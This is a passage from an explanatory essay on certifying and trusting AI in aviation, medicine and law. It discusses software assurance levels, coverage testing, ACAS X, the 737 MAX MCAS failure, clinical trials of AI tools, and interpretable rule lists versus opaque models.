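| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
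| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

At level A, someone other than the developer must verify 30 of the 71 objectives.

A landing gear warning horn shows how the documents are related. The aircraft-level requirement might be to warn the crew if they are about to land with the wheels up. Software engineers turn this into a more exact requirement that the horn sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the wheels are not locked down, or if the pilot presses the test button. Further requirements state which sensor supplies the height and how often the program reads it. For each requirement, a programmer writes code and a tester writes tests.

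Engineers can follow the links from requirements to code to find requirements that have no code, or from code to requirements to find functions that nobody asked for, which they must then remove or account for. Software designers also add some requirements of their own, such as reading the height ten times a second, and must report these to the safety engineers in case one creates a new hazard. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, a trade-press account, adds that engineers also have to show what the software does with failed equipment, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

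### Four tests in place of eight

Testers write tests from the requirements, then use a tool to measure which parts of the code the tests ran. This measure is called *structural coverage*. Code that no test has run points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

The program's decision about the horn has the form "(A and B) or C", where A means that the aircraft is low, B that the wheels are not down and C that the pilot is pressing the test button. Each can be true or false, which gives eight combinations. Level A requires tests that show each condition changing the result while the others stay the same, a criterion called *modified condition/decision coverage*. Four of the eight combinations are enough:

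| Case | A: aircraft low | B: wheels not down | C: test button pressed | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Sounds |
| FTF | False | True | False | Silent |
| TFF | True | False | False | Silent |
| TFT | True | False | True | Sounds |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the horn sounds in one but not the other, so A independently affects the outcome. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT show it for C. The minimum for n conditions is usually n + 1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ for every combination, so a decision with ten conditions can need as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024.

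Testing at the lower levels catches fewer errors. TTF and FTF together satisfy level B because they produce both outcomes of the decision. Code that left out the test button would pass both tests, and only TFT would expose the omission.

Even tests that meet the level A criterion can miss a mistake. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "A and (B or C)". All four cases give the same results as before, and they satisfy the criterion for the faulty expression too. But the test button now does nothing when the aircraft is high. A tester who had read the requirement would press the button at cruising height and find the fault. Engineers therefore have to derive their tests from the requirements, and they use coverage only to find what those tests did not exercise.

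### One test that runs all the code

The method depends on code that takes different paths in different situations, but a neural network's code runs through the same multiplications and additions whether a camera image shows a runway or a cornfield. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, point out in the conference paper *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore achieve 100 per cent coverage. Many networks contain one simple branch, which replaces negative sums with zero, but an ordinary input produces sums of both signs and so takes both sides of the branch. One test would cover the code just as completely if an engineer filled it with random parameters, which would make the network useless.

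An engineer can write a requirement that a neural network must detect other aircraft within a certain distance, but cannot divide it into smaller requirements for particular parameters, because training sets all the parameters together. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides from the joint committee writing a standard for machine learning, contrasts networks with conventional software, whose design people produce for other people to read and whose source code they can trace to the software's purpose. A machine produces a network's detailed design, and people cannot trace that design to the network's purpose.

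The problem is that nobody wrote down what the individual parts of a neural network are supposed to do, but some descriptions blame randomness instead. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, in *HUCAN*, a paper on air traffic management, write that conventional certification relied on verifying deterministic rule-based systems, and that AI models are opaque and may be non-deterministic. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the joint committee's web page, goes further and attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI. That is misleading for a network whose parameters are frozen after training, because the same input then normally gives the same output. Bezzecchi and colleagues are right that such outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. But their claim that the model responds consistently to similar inputs is too generous, since they also list small disturbances of the input among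 the things that developers must test.

The joint committee set out the problem in a document in April 2021. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* describes it as a review of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI.

### What regulators have agreed to

EASA's starting position was to accept machine learning only in components below level B. Developers must also train the model beforehand on labelled examples, so that it does not keep learning in flight. EASA intends to revisit these limits as experience grows.

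For the functions it will consider, the agency replaces part of the usual evidence with *learning assurance*, which means showing that developers found and corrected the errors in the learning process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the developer must show that the data suit the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, test the model on separate data, and quantify how far its performance could drop with new inputs. The developer also records every step from the raw data to the finished model and shows that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the trained model. An investigator could use those records to find the data behind a faulty model, but not to determine which parameters carry out which requirement.

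EASA also wants explanations for two groups. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need technical information about how the model produced its results. Pilots need a much shorter explanation that they can use in the moment. If neither kind of explanation is fully possible, the applicant has to add other safety measures.

The FAA began with particular products and left general guidance for later. Collins Aerospace, which makes avionics, proposed a function that recommends a cruising level to the pilot. A conventional algorithm could do this but needed a lot of computation, so Collins used a small neural network instead. It deliberately chose a function at level D, where the pilot can ignore bad advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended operating conditions, the sources of its training data, the training procedure and the test results. The two then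 agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in a formal document called an issue paper.

Bezzecchi and colleagues present this as proof that existing processes can certify machine learning. One of the three works for Collins. The case supports a narrower conclusion, because Level D does not require developers to trace requirements to the code or measure structural coverage, even for ordinary software. The network therefore never had to pass the checks that cause the most trouble. The engineers could presumably also compare the network's answers with correct ones from the conventional algorithm, a reference that does not exist for a network that recognises runways.

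The joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, would go one level higher. Its first issue covers levels C and D, and the committee has not agreed on guidance for A or B. SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming for June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. The standard appears to have missed that date, as EUROCAE lists it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026.

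EASA worries that the standard will come too late for its own rules, while the FAA thinks the standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA would prefer applicants to write requirements for measurable properties, such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs. Applicants would then show that the installed system meets those requirements. Engineers could still trace each test to a requirement, but they could not trace either to a line of code.

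EASA's rules are not finished either. Its proposal NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, which a second proposal will apply to particular areas of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September 2026 that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that the agency had yet to respond. Individual projects can go ahead in the meantime under special conditions, but slowly. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports Guillaume Soudain, the agency's AI programme manager, as saying that a system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026.

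EASA's latest draft guidance, Proposed Issue 03, seems to require more of symbolic AI than readable rules. According to an unofficial summary by mefby, which covers only the opening chapters, the draft describes a form of assurance for knowledge-based systems that parallels the one for machine learning. The applicant has to show that the knowledge base is correct, complete and representative of the conditions in which the system will work. For a program that suggested diversion airports, this would presumably mean checking its runway lengths and weather limits for every region where the airline flies.

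The applicant also declares the limits within which the system may operate, and the draft treats these limits as a "proxy" for traceability. The reviewer checks that a conclusion arose within them, instead of finding the requirement behind it as they would in a conventional program. According to mefby, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning or reasoning system, because there are too many possible inputs. The draft would also lower the required assurance level by one step for an AI system shown to make flying safer overall, but never where a failure could be catastrophic.

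### A table that nobody wrote by hand

Regulators have already accepted one kind of safety logic for collision avoidance that nobody can read as rules. The older collision avoidance system consists of hand-written logic.

TCAS II, which large American airliners have had to carry since the end of 1993, exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and gives the pilots spoken instructions such as "Climb, climb". For its central test, the system divides the distance to the other aircraft by the speed at which the two are closing, which gives the time left before they meet. Above 20,000 feet, it issues an instruction if that time is below 35 seconds and the aircraft will be too close in height. Two airliners approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots close a quarter of a nautical mile every second, so the instruction comes when they are about 8.75 nautical miles apart. The system then compares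 a climb with a descent, chooses the one that gives more separation, and coordinates with the other aircraft so that they don't both climb.

The designers added many exceptions and special cases around that test, and the original specification became very hard to review. In the early 1990s Nancy Leveson and colleagues rewrote it as tables of conditions that pilots and engineers could check, and the FAA adopted their version. Changing the logic was still slow. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend although TCAS told them to climb. Version 7.1, which is better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft is not following them, did not appear as a standard until 2008.

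ACAS X, the intended successor, starts from a different kind of written statement. Its developers, led by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a list of costs. A near-collision has a very high cost, while an unnecessary instruction or a change of mind has a small one. A computer then calculates the expected cost of each possible instruction in each situation:

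J(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min J(s′, a′)

Here s is the situation (the difference in height, both vertical speeds, the time left and the previous instruction) and a is the choice of instruction, which may be none. C is the immediate cost. P is the probability that the situation becomes s′ a second later, and the last term is the cost of the best choice a′ from there. The computer fills in a table, starting at the moment of closest approach and working backwards.

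A simplified example shows how the costs determine the system's behaviour. Suppose a collision costs 1,000 and an instruction costs 1. If silence leaves a 0.2 per cent chance of a collision and "climb" leaves 0.02 per cent, silence costs 2 and "climb" costs 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, so the system issues the instruction. If the chances were 0.05 and 0.01 per cent, silence would cost 0.5 and the instruction 1.1, so the system would stay silent. In flight, the program looks up the entries closest to the current situation, allows for sensor uncertainty and chooses the instruction with the lowest cost.

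The entries don't include reasons, and developers can't correct a bad instruction by editing one line. They have to adjust the costs or the model and recompute the table, which may also change the instructions in situations where nobody had reported a problem.

RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published the standard for the airliner version of ACAS X in 2018. It fixes the contents of the table, so manufacturers do not each compute their own. The code that reads the table is ordinary software that developers can trace and test under DO-178C. Evidence for the behaviour of the whole system came mainly from simulation. The developers used encounter models based on recorded radar data to generate very large numbers of close encounters, and compared how often aircraft nearly collided when using ACAS X, TCAS II or neither. They reported fewer near-collisions and fewer unnecessary alerts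 with ACAS X than with TCAS II. The FAA began flight tests in 2013.

Outside researchers could also analyse the table mathematically. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues worked out the conditions that guarantee an instruction will keep two aircraft apart, provided that the pilot follows it and the other aircraft behaves as assumed. They checked a version of the table then in development against these conditions and found situations where its instruction conflicted with them, which someone reading through the entries would have been very unlikely to notice.

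Certifiers therefore accepted a written account of what the table is meant to optimise, a calculation that others can repeat, and extensive tests of the result, without requiring readable rules, which the table lacks. Manufacturers normally build collision-avoidance computers to level B, which EASA has not yet opened to machine learning. This difference in treatment is defensible because each table entry solves a problem that people specified in writing, using their model and cost function, whereas a network's parameters are fitted to examples. The program interpolates between entries, so its results lie between values that an engineer can look up. A network gives no such guarantee between two tested inputs, which matters because researchers have trained small networks to replace tables of this kind and save memory.

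### A reasoning engine on a spacecraft

Inference engines are rare in aerospace, but NASA flew one in 1999. Remote Agent, an experimental program, controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for parts of a few days that May. The engineers gave it goals instead of a timed list of commands. One part made a plan, a second carried it out, and a third, Livingstone, used written models of the spacecraft's components to infer what had gone wrong when sensor readings did not match expectations. The ground team simulated faults, such as a camera switch stuck on, and the program diagnosed and worked around them.

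On 18 May the ground team noticed that the ion engine had not shut down when the plan required. The part of the program that executed plans had stopped. The error was in the code that coordinated tasks running at the same time, not in the models of the spacecraft. A task would check whether an event had occurred and, if it had not, go to sleep until another task reported the event. If the report arrived in the brief gap between the check and the sleep, the first task missed it and waited forever. Other tasks were waiting for that one, so all of them were stuck, a condition called *deadlock*.

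Ground tests had not revealed the fault because it occurred only when two events happened in a particular order within a very short time. Two years earlier, in 1997, Klaus Havelund and colleagues at NASA had checked another part of the same component with a *model checker*, a program that goes through every possible order of events in a simplified copy of the software. They found five errors, one of which had the pattern that later caused the deadlock. The developers corrected the code that the team had checked, but similar code elsewhere still had the fault.

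The ground team judged that the deadlock was unlikely to recur and ran a shorter test on 21 May, after which the experiment had met all its objectives. No aviation certifier was involved, and one flight is little evidence of how reliable such engines are in general. But the incident supports EASA's view that reasoning engines need separate oversight, because an expert could have read and approved every statement in Livingstone's models without examining the code that failed.

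### A rule that worked as written

The Boeing 737 MAX is a more serious test of aviation's preference for explicit logic, because in this case the explicit logic contributed to two crashes. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a function called MCAS to counter this. In simplified form, its rule was:

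IF the flaps are up AND the pilot is flying by hand AND the angle of attack is above a limit, THEN tilt the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

The *angle of attack* is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for it, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. All three conditions appeared to hold, so MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots raised the nose with the trim switches on their control columns, which reset MCAS, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

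A trace of either flight would have shown the program applying its rule correctly to the data it received. The level A coverage test would not have helped, because it shows only that each condition in the code affects the result. The code did not check that the two sensors agreed, because no requirement called for it.

The failure came earlier, in the safety assessment, which rates how dangerous a fault would be and therefore determines what the requirements must contain. Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", not as hazardous or catastrophic, which let it justify relying on a single sensor. The classification assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within a few seconds. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by reproducing only the tail movement, without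 the other effects of a faulty sensor, which on the accident flights included a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude.

A design change made the weak assessment worse. MCAS originally worked only at high speed, required a second kind of reading from a sensor that measured the forces on the aircraft, and could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds, dropped the force-sensor requirement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. In October 2019 a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities found that the certification documents had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete function and that Boeing had not kept some of them up to date. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did much of the checking, so fewer people outside the company had the chance to notice these problems.

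Boeing employees had come close to finding the problem by reading and testing the design. According to a congressional investigation published in 2020, a Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The logic was clear enough for an engineer to ask the right question, but nobody was obliged to take the answer to the FAA, much as the lawyers who doubted Robodebt in 2014 had no power to stop it.

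The aircraft also had the kind of fault that traceability is supposed to catch. Boeing's requirements included a standard alert to tell pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software displayed it only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. Boeing's engineers discovered this mismatch in 2017, before either crash, but the company decided that it did not affect safety and postponed the correction.

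The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can no longer move the tail further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column.

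## The argument for requiring inspectable reasons

Doctors, judges and aircraft certifiers want inspectable reasoning for different purposes, but much the same argument lies behind all three. It has five premises:

1. In these fields a decision is acceptable only if someone other than its maker can check its grounds.
2. To check a decision, that person needs the grounds that actually produced it.
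3. Rule-based systems supply those grounds.
4. Neural models do not supply them.
5. The benefit of being able to check outweighs any loss of accuracy.

The conclusion is that these fields should use rule-based systems where they can.

If "only" in the first premise is meant strictly, the argument doesn't need the fifth premise, because a neural model's decisions would be unacceptable however accurate the model was. Courts that review public authorities come close to this position. Hospitals don't hold it, since they buy neural networks that read scans. In medicine, the argument therefore depends on the fifth premise, which is partly quantitative.

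### Treatments that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London disputed the first premise in 2019. He argued that people who expect experts to explain their recommendations have someone like a structural engineer in mind. An engineer can explain why a bridge will carry its load because engineers understand nearly all the causes involved. Doctors often lack that understanding of their treatments. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, although how it works is still uncertain.

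Medical explanations have also been persuasive and wrong. Surgeons long preferred the most extensive form of mastectomy because their theory of cancer implied that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely. A series of trials showed that the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to protect health, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene developed more cancer and died more often than those who did not, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

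London concluded that hospitals should ask whether a system has proved accurate at a specific task, compared with the best alternative, and should use it only for that task. He called a blanket preference for simpler models a lethal prejudice, because a less accurate model misses more disease. Likewise, he argued that the network in the pneumonia case was right about who would die under normal care, and that the mistake was using this prediction to decide who needed care. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he also wrote that professionals routinely overestimate their own judgement and undervalue statistical methods. If so, doctors may wrongly reject good advice even when they can inspect the reasons for it.

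One reply is that a model's inputs vary between hospitals, unlike a lithium tablet. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, cites a network in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. The network could have passed accuracy tests at the same hospital and then failed when the hospital bought new equipment. Rudin thinks an interpretable model would have exposed the problem. London did ask for tests on data from several settings and for continued monitoring, which would probably reveal a drop in accuracy but might not reveal the cause.

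Other philosophers reply that preferring a more accurate system to one doctors understand could itself be a lethal prejudice. A diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor interprets it correctly and the patient accepts the treatment, so a less accurate system that doctors understand may leave patients healthier. This is possible, but because it is a claim about outcomes, its defenders need the same kind of trial that London demands.

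London's argument concerns medicine and does not carry over to law. No empirical trial could have shown that Robodebt's income averaging was lawful. Even in medicine, the argument changes the first premise more than it refutes it. A doctor who prescribes lithium cannot describe how it works but can cite the clinical trials, and another doctor can check them. The doctor's grounds are evidence about the treatment in general, not a chain of reasons about this patient. If checking that evidence is enough, an opaque model supported by good trials can also satisfy the premise.

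### Trials of opaque systems

The MASAI study of breast screening in Sweden is a good trial of this kind. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, according to Lund University, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it.

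The main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the results in January 2026:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
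| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was at most 20 per cent higher than without it. The rate was 12 per cent lower, with a margin of error from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the trial met its aim but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The improvement in the share of cancers found is less likely to be due to chance. According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), earlier analyses of the trial found that radiologists had 44 per cent less reading work with AI and that 29 per cent more cancers were detected.

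This is close to what London asked for. The trial showed that screening with the network was at least about as good as screening without it, and nobody had to read the network's reasons to establish this. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial tested the network and radiologists together. It also compared them with other radiologists, not with a program whose reasoning people could read.

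The evidence on language models is weaker. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, an advice tool used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most of the clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. As they fill in a patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o model reviews it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a message that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can ignore the advice.

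Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. Independent doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits, which would be a large benefit if it improved patients' outcomes.

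There are several reasons to doubt that it did. Penda telephoned patients eight days later, but only about four in ten answered. Of those, 3.8 per cent in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. The independent doctors rated written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been only in the notes. Doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

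A second trial of the tool, reported in Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), measured patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and again assigned clinical officers at random. An expert panel judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit, although a small one remains possible. The panel again found better records in the AI group, and reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool.

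London's standard is also demanding. The mammography system meets that standard when used as it was in the Swedish clinics. The Kenyan adviser does not yet meet it, even though its first study, which covered nearly 40,000 visits, looked impressive.

### Experts who misreport their reasons

The second premise requires the reasons that actually produced a decision, which people often cannot give. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right and said they chose it for its quality. None of them mentioned its position. Clancey's physicians, who followed rules they could not justify, are a milder medical example. If hospitals and courts accept experts whose stated reasons may not be the real ones, it seems unfair to reject a model for the same fault.

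The usual reply is that other people can question experts and hold them liable. A lawyer in court can ask a doctor what she would have done if the patient had been older, then compare her answer with her other cases. A regulator can take away her licence. A public authority that gives a reason for one decision will struggle to defend the opposite reason in the next. A stated reason can therefore restrict what an expert does later, even if it did not cause the original decision.

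This is a good defence of human experts, but it only partly supports preferring rules to neural networks. An engineer can test a network by changing the patient's age and running it again, and will probably learn more than a lawyer does from cross-examining an expert. But often nobody is accountable for the network. Rudin compares companies that sell opaque risk scores to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The companies profit from the scores, while prisoners suffer the consequences of mistakes in them. Legislators could make the companies liable for these mistakes even if the models stayed opaque.

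How far the second premise holds depends on what the person checking wants to know. Suppose a network raises the propranolol alert for a patient with asthma. A pharmacist can confirm from a textbook that the alert is right without knowing how the network produced it, but she cannot tell from the textbook whether the network will raise the alert for the next such patient. An engineer investigating a missed alert needs to know what actually caused the network to miss it.

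*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, published in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, argues that even approximate explanations of an opaque model can help clinicians to understand what it does and to justify decisions based on it. It also argues that these explanations can make clinician and model more accurate together. Such explanations meet the pharmacist's needs better than the engineer's.

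Rudin objects that an explanation which agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones. If it agreed every time, nobody would need the original model. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's outputs can give the wrong reasons for them. For example, a score for reoffending might use age and criminal record but never race. Because all three are correlated in American data, a second model could reproduce most of the scores from race and "explain" that a person scored highly because they are black. A judge who believed this would look for a fault in how the score treats race, which it doesn't use.

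The fourth premise, that neural models do not supply their grounds, is hard to judge from a model's output alone. AI Consult gives a written rationale with each signal, which a clinician can check against the patient. But the screen does not show whether the reasons in the rationale produced the signal, and tests of such rationales on other models have had mixed results.

### A clear model and a missed mistake

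Rule-based systems give the reasons for their conclusions, except for the justifications that a trace omits. It is less certain that people use those reasons well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with help from a statistical model. Some saw the model's formula, which multiplied each fact about the flat by a number and added up the results. Others saw only its predicted price. The formula used either two facts or eight, but both versions predicted the same price for nearly every flat by design. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

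As the researchers expected, people who saw the two-fact formula were best at working out what the model would predict. But they followed its advice on ordinary flats no more closely than people who saw an opaque model that used eight facts. This was unfortunate because the model was more accurate than they were.

An invented flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it priced this flat far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the $350,000 figure on the screen corrected the price less than people who could not. The second experiment repeated the result with prices closer to the American average.

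The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the flat itself. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the clear model then corrected its mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of the clear model almost disappeared.

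The participants were members of the public who received a flat fee of a few dollars and lost nothing by being wrong. A pharmacist reading a two-line trace about a drug she knows is in a better position to catch an error. The formula was also not a trace of if-then rules, although it was about as simple as a learned model can be. Still, the result counts against the common assumption that showing people how a model works helps them catch its errors. The same problem occurs in practice when doctors dismiss readable alerts without reading them.

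Participants in the experiments used a model one case at a time and were told to produce an answer. The experiments did not test people who had an afternoon to study the formula, and who might well have asked why a third bathroom adds as much as the first. The researchers who found the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data were doing that kind of review. So the third premise is easier to defend for the people who approve and audit a system than for the people who use it. The experiments suggest two easy ways to help users, asking for their own estimate first and pointing out unusual cases, and neither requires a readable model.

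### What readable models cost in accuracy

The fifth premise matters only if a readable system is less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that it must be, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age, blood pressure or number of previous convictions. She writes that complex methods such as neural networks often do no better on such data than a short list of rules or a points score.

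She also argues that readability can increase accuracy. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. When the team ran different algorithms on the same data, performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more by reading the results, noticing false assumptions and faults in the data, and correcting them before the next attempt. In the end, the best predictors were simple models.

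Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, the commercial tool that scored Eric Loomis as likely to reoffend. Rudin and her colleagues wrote a program called CORELS that finds short rule lists in data. From records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced this list:

- IF the person is male and aged 18 to 20, THEN predict an arrest within two years.
- ELSE IF the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, THEN predict an arrest.
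- ELSE IF the person has more than three previous offences, THEN predict an arrest.
- ELSE predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that makes this quantity as small as possible:

(number of wrong predictions ÷ number of people) + λ × (number of rules)

The value λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.005, the program adds a rule only if it corrects at least five more predictions in every 1,000. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to discard large groups of lists that cannot contain the best one. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. An analyst therefore knows that no other list of the permitted kind scores better on that data.

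*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares rule lists from CORELS with COMPAS on ten test sets. On average, the rule lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 per cent, a difference well within the variation between test sets. The researchers counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest.

The comparison shows that courts were paying for a secret model that was no more accurate than the rule list. It does not show that a rule list can replace a neural network, because COMPAS is not one. Experts designed it, as Rudin notes, and it was opaque only because its owner kept it secret. Both methods were wrong about one person in three, and both wrongly predicted arrest much more often for black defendants than for white ones. A readable model can be as unfair as an opaque one, but a defence lawyer can at least see that the first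 rule in the list counts being male against a young defendant and ask a court whether that is lawful.

Simpler models also leave less room for data-entry errors. COMPAS uses a questionnaire with more than 130 items. If clerks type 1 per cent of the answers wrongly, about 73 per cent of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake. Not every mistake changes the score, but a list that needs only age, sex and previous offences gives clerks fewer chances to make one.

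Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. She also proposed a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she wrote with colleagues, makes the first proposal stricter by requiring an organisation that uses an opaque model to *prove* that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Rudin and her colleagues expect that such a law would nearly eliminate opaque models from high-stakes decisions. That seems right, but partly because it is so hard to prove that no such interpretable model could be built. The reporting rule is more practical. It would have revealed the problem with COMPAS with little effort, and a hospital could still choose an opaque model when it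 was much more accurate.

For images, the difference is usually large. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, but thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability into those networks without losing accuracy. Such a network may show which part of an image it matched to a known example, but a radiologist still cannot follow the whole calculation as a list of rules.

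Free text is similar, and Penda has tried both decision trees and a language model. In 2019 and 2020 it added decision trees for some common conditions to its electronic records. Within a year, its clinicians' adherence to guidelines had risen to over 90 per cent, compared with a national baseline of 40 per cent. Penda had made other improvements at the same time, so the rise cannot all be attributed to the trees. The trees also covered only the conditions they were written for, and clinicians still made many mistakes in taking histories, diagnosing and managing patients. Penda turned to a language model because it could comment on any visit from the clinician's own notes. According to Penda, the rules worked very well for what they covered, and the language model's main advantage was that it covered more.

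### How many errors must reviewers catch?

When an opaque system is more accurate than a readable one, human reviewers must catch enough of the readable system's errors to make up the difference. In a hypothetical case where the opaque system makes 20 errors per 1,000 cases and the readable one makes 40, reviewers must catch half of the readable system's errors to match the opaque system's accuracy. This assumes for now that reviewers can catch errors only in the readable system, because they can see a faulty step only there.

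Reviewers also make mistakes. Let c be the share of the 40 errors that they catch, and s the share of the 960 correct results that they wrongly change. The number of errors left after review is

40 × (1 − c) + 960 × s

This equals 20 when c = 0.5 + 24s. Because there are 24 times as many correct results as errors, even a careful reviewer can do a lot of damage:

| Correct results that reviewers spoil | Errors this adds per 1,000 cases | Share of original errors they must catch |
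|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| 1 in 200 | 4.8 | 62% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6 | 74% |
| 1 in 50 | 19.2 | 98% |

If they spoil more than about 1 in 48, the readable system cannot draw level even if they catch every error.

Reviewers can catch some of the opaque system's errors. A radiologist, for example, can look at a marked spot and see that it is harmless. Assuming that reviewers catch none therefore favours the readable system too much. If they catch 30 per cent of the opaque system's 20 errors and never overturn a correct answer from either system, 14 errors remain. They must then catch 65 per cent of the readable system's errors to reduce those to 14 as well.

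But the calculation leaves out the main advantage of written rules, which is that people can correct them. Suppose 25 of the 40 errors come from one bad rule, such as the one about salbutamol inhalers. If a pharmacist corrects that rule without causing new errors, the system will make 15 errors per 1,000 cases, fewer than the opaque system, even if nobody reviews individual cases. Engineers can retrain a network after finding a fault, but they cannot be sure that retraining will change only the faulty behaviour.

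The calculation also gives every error equal weight, but a hospital might accept ten unnecessary alerts to avoid one missed poisoning. In law, where each decision must be justified on its own grounds, the total may be irrelevant.

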